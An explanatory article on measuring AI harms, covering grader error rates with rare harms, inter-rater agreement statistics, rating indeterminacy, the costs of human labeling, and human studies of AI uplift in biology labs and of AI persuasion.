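# Human and automated measurement of AI harms: when each is reliable and how to spot-check automated graders

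## What it means to measure an AI harm, by hand or by machine

Measuring an AI harm means estimating how often an AI system produces a particular kind of harmful output, and how severe those outputs are. The outputs may be chatbot replies, images, or the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools). The result is usually a harm rate, which is the share of a system's outputs, on a stated set of inputs, that meet a written definition of the harm. Some authors call this a "defect rate".

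A grader is the person or program that applies the definition to each output. An automated grader can be a fixed rule such as a keyword match, a trained classifier, or a large language model that receives the criteria in its prompt (an LLM judge). The rubric is the set of written definitions, scale and examples that a grader applies. People grade slowly and often disagree with one another. Automated graders can process a very large number of outputs, but they can repeat the same mistake across all of them.

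### The steps of a measurement

Measuring a harm starts with defining it. Terms like "stereotyping" and "psychological safety" are too vague to apply to a particular reply. *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, a September 2024 Microsoft article by Ray, describes how Hanna Wallach's team at Microsoft Research draws on linguistics and the social sciences to turn such concepts into concrete definitions, a step called systematization. For harms to people with disabilities, the team first worked out what fair representation would mean and consulted community leaders about it.

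A definition of harm can be precise and still be a bad one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine counting an output as harmful whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Any grader could apply that rule perfectly, but the resulting rate would have no bearing on safety. Some harms also lie partly outside the output. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, give the example of misinformation. A grader can check a reply's factual accuracy from the text, but it takes studies with users to learn whether people believe it, and research on the wider systems around the AI to learn how it spreads.

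Next come the inputs. Microsoft's *Measure potential harms*, a guide for developers, recommends a diverse set of prompts that are likely to produce the harm, such as a question about making an undetectable poison from household chemicals. Because testers pick these prompts for their likelihood of causing trouble, the harm rate on them is not the rate in ordinary use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones, a ratio of about two. Users also send hateful requests more often, and after weighting the estimates are about 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries. (The method treats every failure to refuse as harmful,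 which is crude.)

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers collecting outputs have to decide what to count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate from the published figures what share of the 1,640 responses were judged more harmful than the refusal.

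The grader then applies the rubric, using either two categories or a severity scale, and the testers report frequency and severity together. In practice, testers tend to omit severity. Of the 210 safety benchmarks (standard test sets) that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those had levels that the developers justified by prior research, industry standards or usage policies.

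### Known harms and unknown ones

Measuring a harm requires knowing which harm to look for. Testers find new harms by red teaming, which means probing a system freely to make it misbehave. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends open-ended probing first, then a list of harms with definitions and examples, then systematic measurement. It also warns against using individual examples as a metric of how pervasive a harm is. If an expert finds ten dangerous replies in an afternoon by choosing each prompt based on the previous reply, the fraction of prompts that produced them doesn't measure how common such replies are.

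Red teaming and measurement inform each other. At Microsoft, the red team passes an issue to a separate measurement team, which assesses how serious it is. According to *AI Red Teaming* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, examples from Microsoft's weekly red-teaming sprints became starting points for large measurement sets.

A measurement set built this way covers only harms that somebody has thought of. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed test only predefined, known risks. Some harms surface only after release. Weidinger and colleagues give an example from medicine, where reports to an incident database helped doctors discover heart inflammation as a side effect of COVID-19 vaccination.

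### By hand first, then by machine

Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* divides the work into four stages (identify, measure, mitigate, operate). For known harms, it recommends both manual and automated measurement, "starting with manual measurement".

The guidance describes three uses for manual measurement. Developers can keep checking a small set of priority problems by hand until the harm no longer appears. They can define and report metrics by hand until automated measurement is reliable enough to use alone. They can also spot-check the automated grader by having people re-grade a sample of what it has already scored. Automated measurement is used for broad coverage and for continuous monitoring to catch regressions, meaning harms that return or grow as the system and its use change.

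Grading by hand first matters because it tests the rubric as well as the system. Microsoft advises developers to grade a small set manually to confirm that the results are consistent and the criteria are well defined. If two careful people interpret a criterion differently, an automated grader will still apply a single interpretation to every output, and the ambiguity won't be visible in the final percentage.

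Automation does not end the manual work either. Microsoft researchers published a framework for automated harm measurement in 2023. By September 2024, the company offered customers a tool in which a language model plays a user trying to elicit, for example, sexual content, and then rates the replies. Ray reports that groups of experts regularly check the tool's ratings against human ratings.

What the guidance does not supply is a standard for "reliable enough". That takes some arithmetic.

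### Four rates, and the trouble with rare harms

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and an automated grader labels them all. Throughout, "positive" means "harmful". The columns of the table show whether the outputs are actually harmful. In practice, human reference labels have to stand in for this, and they can be wrong.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
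| Grader flags the output | 90 (correct flags) | 999 (false alarms) | 1,089 |
| Grader does not flag it | 10 (misses) | 98,901 (correct passes) | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Four rates describe this table:

- Prevalence is the true share of harmful outputs: 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%.
- Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the grader leaves unflagged: 98,901 out of 99,900, or 99%.
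- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact harmful: 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity sounds excellent. Yet here eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, and anyone who reads the share of flagged outputs as the harm rate will report 1.1%, about eleven times the truth. The cause is the size of the harmless group, since one percent of 99,900 swamps ninety percent of 100. In general,

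share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence),

and precision is the first term divided by the whole sum.

When harm is rare, the second term dominates. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase precision to only 9%, whereas raising specificity to 99.9% would increase it to 47%. Precision also depends on both the grader and the data. If 10% of the outputs were harmful, the original grader's flags would be right 91% of the time. Developers who test a grader on a balanced set of harmful and harmless examples can therefore measure a much higher precision than the grader will have in real use.

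Prevalences this low occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thinking and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe users' situations, not harmful replies, but the detection problem is the same. About 4% of the flags from the grader in the table would be correct at a prevalence of 0.05%, and fewer than 1% at 0.01%. OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off in a footnote and compared it to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

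OpenAI also runs tests on conversations selected for their difficulty. Undesired replies are common enough in these conversations to count precisely, but the company notes that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

### Three questions behind one "accuracy" figure

Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a grader labels correctly, is a poor summary of its performance. The grader in the table is 98.99% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish how well a grader answers three different questions: whether a particular output is harmful, what a system's harm rate is, and which of two systems is worse.

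A grader can estimate the rate of harm correctly while misjudging many individual outputs. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small language models label 500 tweets, 43.0% of which human annotators had marked as hate speech. One model, Zephyr, also labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the benign ones. The rates matched only because these errors happened to cancel out, with about 68 in each direction. With the same error rates on a collection where only 5% of tweets were hateful, Zephyr would label about 26% as hateful. These percentages come from small models labelling tweets and will not carry over to current graders of AI outputs, but errors can cancel out in this way with any grader.

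Machine-learning researchers treat estimating a rate as a separate task. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a research competition, calls this task quantification and distinguishes it from classifying single items. A worked example in *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) illustrates that quantification can be accurate even when the classifier is not. In general, though, counting an imperfect classifier's labels is not a sound way to estimate a rate.

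The grader in the table is the reverse case. Its harm rate is useless as it stands, but it is a good filter. People who read the 1,089 outputs it flagged will find 90 of the 100 harmful ones without reading the other 98,911.

The grader might also be useful for comparing systems. Suppose a second system has a true harm rate of 0.2%, double the first. The grader would flag about 1.18% of its outputs, against 1.09% for the first. With enough outputs, it would rank the two correctly, but the second system's rate would look only slightly higher. This works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on both systems. If the safer system writes long, careful discussions of dangerous subjects, and the grader wrongly flags 1.5% of its harmless outputs instead of 1%, its flagged share rises to 1.59% and it looks worse than the other system.

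Chouldechova and colleagues say that two rates can be compared only when they estimate comparable quantities and each validly measures its own quantity. They give a medical example in which nobody would compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, however large the trial.

An LLM judge that agrees only weakly with people on single items may or may not rank systems as they do. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five current judges 4,000 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. All five agreed weakly with the voters on single pairs, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The judges differed far more in how well they ranked nine systems. Two judges with kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30 put 34 of the 36 possible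 pairs of systems in the same order as the voters did, while another judge did so for 21. The study is small and concerns preferences, not harms, and each pair has just one person's vote.

### A count of zero

Developers sometimes report that a test produced no harmful outputs. If harm occurs independently with probability p on each prompt, the chance that n prompts produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A system with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs on it 59% of the time. If a system produces none, we can be 95% confident that its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%.

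If a system produces no harmful outputs on 299 test prompts, we can be 95% confident that its harm rate is below 1%. Lower rates can still cause many harms at scale. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the failure probability, so at a rate of 0.1%, a million queries produce about a thousand harmful outputs. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful outputs. Comparing two systems takes more data than bounding one system's rate. By Kaur's calculation, a test needs about 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting that one has half the other's 1% harm rate.

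The 0.57% bound assumes that the grader misses nothing. If the grader catches only a fraction of harmful outputs, we have to divide the bound by that fraction, so at 90% sensitivity it becomes 0.64%. Kotte found that Zephyr caught 27% of offensive tweets. If a grader with that sensitivity flagged nothing, the bound would be 2.1%. The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent, but many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. With ten prompts per template and a modest correlation among them, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

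More data of the same kind doesn't show how a system handles inputs that the test set leaves out. A system might refuse every one-line request in English but comply late in a long conversation or in another language. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users. It is still unknown how closely the benchmarks resemble what real attackers type, because no large public collection of such attacks seems to exist.

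## How people label harms and how far their labels can be trusted

A grader's measured sensitivity, specificity and precision are only as trustworthy as the human labels it is compared against, and two careful people often label the same output differently. How testers should respond depends on whether one labeler made a mistake or the two disagree about what counts as harmful.

### From rubric to final label

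If a chatbot urges a user not to self-harm but mentions a method in passing, raters will disagree on how to label the reply unless the rubric covers such cases. A good rubric also specifies whether to judge one reply or the whole conversation, how to treat a partial refusal, and whether the user's apparent intent matters. It includes borderline examples of both harmful and acceptable replies. According to *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from Tufts University and a US Army research center, rubrics often make labels more consistent because they replace one overall impression with several narrower questions.

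Raters then practise on outputs with explained answers and take a qualifying test on new ones. The test should include borderline cases, since almost anyone can recognise the obvious ones. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), all 202 recruits passed a short test of English literacy and reading comprehension. Of the 108 who went on to rate harmful requests, 8 failed checks that only required them to enter a number within a certain range.

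At least two trained raters label each output without seeing each other's answers. When they disagree, an adjudicator (a more experienced rater or a small panel) reads the output and the raters' reasons, then decides. Testers should keep the original labels and use those to measure agreement, because adjudication removes the disagreements. If most disputes concern partial refusals, for example, testers need to rewrite the rule for partial refusals and relabel the affected outputs. Adjudication doesn't catch errors that the raters share, because the adjudicator reviews only the outputs they disagree on.

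Testers also have to choose between crowd workers, who are cheap and plentiful, and domain experts. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* bases the choice on what a rater has to know. Judging clinical safety takes clinicians, because fluent medical advice that includes a dangerous dose will look fine to most crowd workers. Users are the right people to judge whether a reply feels condescending to them. The review adds that disagreement among experts often tells us more than agreement among people who can't see the relevant distinctions. Two crowd workers may agree, for example, only because neither recognized the dangerous dose.

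### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose raters A and B each call 5% of outputs harmful, and both call the same 2% harmful:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| A: harmless | 3% | 92% | 95% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

They agree on 94% of all outputs. But both call nearly everything harmless, so they would agree most of the time even if they handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

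kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept the same share of "harmful" labels. Both would say "harmful" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of outputs and "harmless" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. At least one rater called 8% of the outputs harmful, but the two agreed on only a quarter of those.

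A rater who marked every output harmless would agree with B on 95% of them, more than A does, but would have a kappa of 0 with B.

Kappa also depends on how common the harmful labels are. If A and B each called half of the outputs harmful and still agreed on 94%, kappa would be 0.88. So a kappa from a balanced test set can't be compared with one from ordinary traffic, and testers should publish the full table alongside kappa.

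Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both label every output, and it treats all disagreements as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to outputs that some raters skipped, and to severity scales. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

In the example, observed disagreement is 6% and chance disagreement is 9.5%, so alpha is also about 0.37. The two statistics match here because A and B use "harmful" equally often, though with few outputs alpha also includes a small correction. On a severity scale, testers can weight each disagreement by its size. With squared distances, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 3 and 4. Neither statistic measures whether the raters are right, so two raters who make the same mistakes can score a perfect 1.

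### Slips and real disagreement

A kappa of 0.37 could come from tired raters or from thoughtful raters with different standards. If three raters each mislabel 5% of outputs by accident, independently of one another, their majority vote will be wrong only 0.7% of the time, so extra raters greatly reduce accidental errors.

Suppose that 40% of people sincerely regard a certain joke as harmful. By majority vote, a random panel of three will call it harmful about 35% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. The larger panel's verdict is more consistent, but someone who sees only the verdict can't tell that 40% of people consider the joke harmful.

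Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, which is too few to tell these situations apart. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used far more to judge short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part, 123 people in the US each judged the last turn of the same 350 conversations, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and policy breaches. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the US and India.

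The researchers removed 19 of the 123 US raters for poor work. Some had finished suspiciously fast, and others had given every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters (21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 13 multiracial and 25 white) had each rated all 350 conversations. With that many ratings per conversation, a researcher can repeatedly draw panels of three or five raters from the pool and see how often the verdict changes.

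Aroyo and colleagues also compared how much raters agreed within each ethnic group, and the results depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did when measured by inter-rater reliability (statistics such as kappa and alpha). When measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed significantly more than the others and multiracial raters significantly less. The two measures can differ when one group gives the same answer to almost everything, because that raises both raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance. The groups are also small, so any ranking of them is tentative.

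The 350 conversations in DICES varied in how provocative they were, and in-house experts rated more than 40% of them as benign. Li and colleagues looked for disputed cases instead. They had a language model rewrite 5,692 harmful requests at eleven levels of harmfulness, from innocent to plainly dangerous, and used a selection algorithm to pick 150 that were mostly in the middle of that range. One hundred people in the US, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, rated every request from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues told them to imagine that an AI assistant had answered helpfully and accurately. The scale ran from a question about the weather at the bottom to a question about trafficking children at the top.

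The raters easily separated clear cases, giving the harmful requests in a small control set an average score of 92 and the benign ones an average of 7. They disagreed most about requests at the middle and upper-middle levels. One of the most disputed was a question about which tools the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Someone might ask this for a dissertation or to do harm, and raters couldn't tell which from the request.

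Features of the requests, such as whether they involved self-harm, harm to children or crime, accounted for about 27% of the variation in the ratings. The raters' own traits accounted for about 2%, or about 7% with combinations of traits included. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, religion and income did not predict how harshly people rated overall, but the weight they gave to particular subjects, including harm to children, differed slightly by race.

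These percentages describe how high the ratings were, not how much raters disagreed. If a mention of children raises everyone's rating by 20 points, it explains a lot of variation without causing any disagreement. A better way to test whether disagreement is real is to see if a person's ratings can be predicted from their other ratings. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 100 of a rater's scores and had it predict the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average scores instead.

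Carelessness alone would not produce that gain, so at least some of the disagreement comes from people rating in consistently different ways. Part of this may only be habit, since some people give everything high ratings. The study used English requests that were chosen to be contentious and judged by Americans, so we can't tell from it how often people would disagree about ordinary chatbot replies.

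### Clinicians disagree too

In 2025, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model replies in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on how often they called replies undesirable. At 74% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.48 if each clinician called half the replies undesirable, but only 0.19 if each called a fifth undesirable.

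OpenAI concluded from the same reviews that GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o. Disagreement among the clinicians doesn't by itself overturn that result, because random inconsistencies that affect both models equally only shrink the measured gap, just as they do with an automated grader. However, clinicians who recognised and favoured the newer model's style could widen it. The absolute rate of undesired replies is less reliable, because a strict clinician and a lenient one would report different rates for the same model.

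### Forcing a single answer

Even a single rater can find that the criteria allow more than one answer. "You people never learn" might be an insult to an ethnic group or a complaint about a football team, and a rater without the context could defend either label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can come from missing context or a vague definition of the harm.

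Most labelling tasks make raters choose one answer even when they find more than one reasonable, and this loses information. Suppose 35% of raters label an output harmful and 65% label it harmless. Each rater might find only their chosen label reasonable. Or 20% might find only "harmful" reasonable, 50% might find only "harmless" reasonable, and the other 30% might find both reasonable and pick one at random. The votes are the same, but 35% of raters find "harmful" reasonable in the first case and 50% do in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of forced choices can distinguish such cases.

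Making raters choose a single label distorts tests of automated graders. Suppose that people and a grader would both rate an output as borderline, but people tend to label such outputs "harmful" and the grader tends to label them "harmless". The test will record an error even though their assessments match. Another grader might match the human labels by luck and get credit for it. To avoid this, Guerdan and colleagues ask raters for a response set, meaning every label they consider reasonable.

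Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that an LLM judge chosen by forced-choice agreement could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen using response sets. For toxic online comments, for example, Mistral Small ranked best against response sets but second worst against forced choices.

That example needs some caution, because the comment dataset contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to model the share of raters answering "not toxic" or "hard to say" who would also have accepted "toxic". In an analysis with five judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge when they set this share at 20% or less, and Mistral Small was the best at 30% or more. So the choice of judge can depend on something that forced-choice labels do not record, but the example doesn't establish which judge was better.

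A simple remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. This is more specific than the "unsure" option in DICES, which a rater might also choose after failing to understand the conversation. If raters answer "yes" to 4% of outputs and "maybe" to another 3%, testers can report a harm rate of 4% on a narrow reading of the definition and 7% on a broad one. Whoever uses the result can then decide how to treat the "maybe" answers. For example, a company filtering messages to children might count every "maybe" as harmful.

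Guerdan and colleagues also ran simulations to see how many ratings each item needs. Decisions based on a single rating differed from the decision of the whole rater population on 30% of items. Three ratings per item helped more than any other change they tried, and a task with a complete set of options did as well with one rating as one with an incomplete set did with three. Careless errors had a fairly modest effect on which judge came out best but a large effect on the estimated harm rate. The data were artificial, so the exact figures won't carry over to a real labelling project.

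### Anchoring, fatigue, strain and cost

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that long sessions and exposure to a model's suggestions can change how people rate. Anchoring, the tendency to favor an answer already seen, matters a lot when harm is rare. The grader described earlier flagged 1,089 outputs, 999 of them wrongly. If checkers see each flag first and accept one in five of the wrong ones, they will confirm about 290 outputs instead of 90, and the grader's precision will appear to be 27% when it is 8%. Spot-checkers should therefore label outputs before they see the grader's label.

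The examples on a rating scale can also anchor people's ratings. Li and colleagues used child trafficking as the example for a score of 100. With that scale, a rater may give a fraud request a lower number than they would if the top example were milder.

Fatigue is harder to see in the finished labels. The raters in PluriHarms took a median of 65 minutes, beginning with 60 questions about their values and personality. After a two-minute break, they rated the 150 requests in random order. The random order kept fatigue from always affecting the same requests, but tired raters would still have added noise. Testers can measure this by showing raters a few of the same outputs early and late in a session and comparing the answers. They can also mix in outputs with known labels. When harm is rare, some of these have to be clearly harmful, because a rater who has stopped reading and marks everything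 harmless will get every harmless one right.

Screening gives a rough idea of how common poor work is. Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of their US raters, and Li and colleagues removed 7%. The two teams used different tests, so the gap doesn't show that one group of raters was more careful.

Grading replies about suicide or child abuse for hours can distress people, so employers should let graders skip items, take breaks and get support. Li and colleagues kept explicit material out of their requests and showed no model replies, so their raters had a milder task than many professional graders do. The measured harm rate may also fall if the graders most troubled by the material skip it or quit, because the remaining labels will come from people who are less troubled by it. Testers should record skipped items as missing, never as harmless, and check who skipped them.

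Li and colleagues paid raters $15 an hour, which comes to about $16 per person at the median completion time, or 11 cents per rating, including time spent on the questionnaires. At that rate, three labels on each of 3,000 outputs would cost a little under $1,000 before recruitment and platform fees. But these raters labeled short requests. If clinicians charged $150 an hour and needed three minutes per conversation, the same 9,000 labels would take 450 hours and cost $67,500.

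### Are human labels a gold standard?

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* argues against the common practice of treating human labels as the truth when testing a grader, because the labels contain errors of their own. In a set of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, human raters might catch 90 of the harmful ones and wrongly label 18 of the 900 harmless ones as harmful. If a grader copied these labels, mistakes included, its measured sensitivity would be 100%. A perfect grader would score only 83%, because it would flag just 90 of the 108 outputs that people labelled harmful.

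When harm is rare, false alarms inflate human counts as well as automated ones. These raters mislabel 2% of harmless outputs as harmful, so if 0.1% of outputs were harmful, they would report a harm rate of about 2.1%.

Statisticians can account for errors in reference labels with methods such as latent-variable models, which treat the true label as unknown and estimate each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement among several raters. The simplest versions assume that raters make mistakes independently, so if all the raters believe a persuasive but false reply, these models treat their agreement as evidence that the reply is fine.

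The strength of this objection depends on the harm. Whether a reply recommends a lethal dose or cites a nonexistent court case is a matter of fact that can be checked with a pharmacist or a legal database, and the result should override the raters' labels, however many raters agree. For such errors, the review recommends expert review or outside verification when raters disagree substantially.

No database can settle whether a joke demeans people, because the harm lies partly in how people understand the joke. If careful raters who know the context call it demeaning and an automated grader does not, there is no independent evidence to support the grader's label. The measurement is of human judgment, so human labels remain the reference. Individual labels can still be wrong, because a rater may misread the joke, miss a slur from another dialect or click the wrong button. The way to find such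 errors is to ask better-informed people to look again.

Testers who use this defence have to say whose judgment they are measuring. "3% of replies are demeaning" is incomplete if young and old raters would answer differently, or if the people a joke is about would answer differently from everyone else. A more precise result would give the group the raters came from, the share of replies that most of them judged demeaning, and the share that a substantial minority did.

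## Harms that still need human measurement

Human labels are slow, costly and fallible, so testers need a good reason to use them where a program could do the work. Human labels are justified in four cases: when nobody has written a rubric for the harm yet, when the harm is an effect on people that the output alone doesn't reveal, when judging the output takes expert knowledge, and when the event is so new or so serious that a person has to take responsibility for the finding. Even then, programs can usually do part of the work.

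### Harms without a rubric

Red teaming comes before scoring because a rubric covers only harms that somebody has already thought of. People are good at red teaming because when they get an odd reply, they can work out what is odd about it and choose the next question to learn more.

Microsoft's Foundry safety evaluations use language models to attack a developer's application and to label its replies for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. Microsoft warns in its note on the service that it did not design the tool to replace manual red teaming tailored to an application's domain, uses and users. It also wants domain experts to judge before release whether the testing was thorough enough.

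The service's measure of hateful and unfair content covers some groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity and nationality, but not disability, religion or sexuality. If a disability charity's chatbot made demeaning remarks about wheelchair users, the service might still return a rate near zero, which could be accurate for the groups it covers. To find the problem, somebody would have to talk to the chatbot the way the charity's clients do.

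The best argument for automation here is the volume of testing required. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singapore government agency, launched a pilot in February 2025 in which specialist firms tested 17 AI applications, nearly all of them already in use. One firm made thousands of automated attacks on Changi Airport's chatbot. To be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts, which is too many to write by hand. Another firm, Guardrails AI, claims in the pilot's report that about 10,000 are enough, but with that many a tester would see no failures 37% of the time.

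People still chose what the firms' software should look for. Guardrails AI based its prompts for the airport on imagined users it had developed with the airport's business side. For a Malaysian customer-service chatbot, AIDX started with seed prompts about local religious, racial and cultural sensitivities. Programs can safely produce thousands of variations on a concern people have raised, and they can score the replies once people have agreed on a rubric. They may also find something new, but a person has to decide whether it is a harm.

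### Effects on people: help in the laboratory

AI developers and governments worry that chatbots could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. An automated grader can check whether a chatbot's instructions are correct, but not whether a beginner could carry them out in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had the use of a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 76 could search the internet but not use language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had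 to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent protein. Together, these tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with access to language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes effects ranging from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

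The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models may also have helped partially, since a larger share of the model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

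Text grading alone would have suggested a much larger effect. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, so a tester with only those scores could easily have concluded that a chatbot gives a beginner expert-level help. Even specialists and skilled forecasters overestimated how many participants would succeed, predicting that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

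Part of the gap arose because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Some of the work is also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Asking people whether a chatbot would help them was also unreliable. Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

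Machines did much of the grading even in this trial. An automated counter measured how many cells were alive, and DNA sequencing showed whether participants had assembled the right molecules. Staff mixed the samples so that assessors couldn't tell which group each came from. The trial needed human participants because the harm depends on what people can do with a model's help, but reading a physical result is safe to automate. Written tests take less work than a trial and are useful for choosing which models justify another eight-week one, since a model that gets the procedure wrong on paper is unlikely to help anyone perform it. The models in this trial date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

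### Effects on people: persuasion

A persuasive message can change what someone believes or does, even though it may contain nothing that counts as harmful under a rubric. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human, and a control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

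The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, competitive debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers. The AI models moved people further than every group did:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
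| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and professional canvassers by 6.6%. Giving to charity isn't a harm, but the same ability could serve a scam or a disinformation campaign.

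The experiments also provide the best argument for measuring persuasion by machine. Hackenburg and colleagues used a program to count the factual claims in each conversation. The AI made about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

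A tester with only the transcripts would have seen that the AI wrote far more and made more claims, and might well have guessed that it was more persuasive. But the tester could not have told whether it moved people by half a point or by fifty, and would not have known to count all claims. Counting only the accurate ones seems at least as sensible, but it fits the results less well (75%). Hackenburg and colleagues could choose between the two measures only because they had people's answers to compare them with.

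The count may not work for other outcomes either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. A transcript also doesn't record what happens afterwards. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

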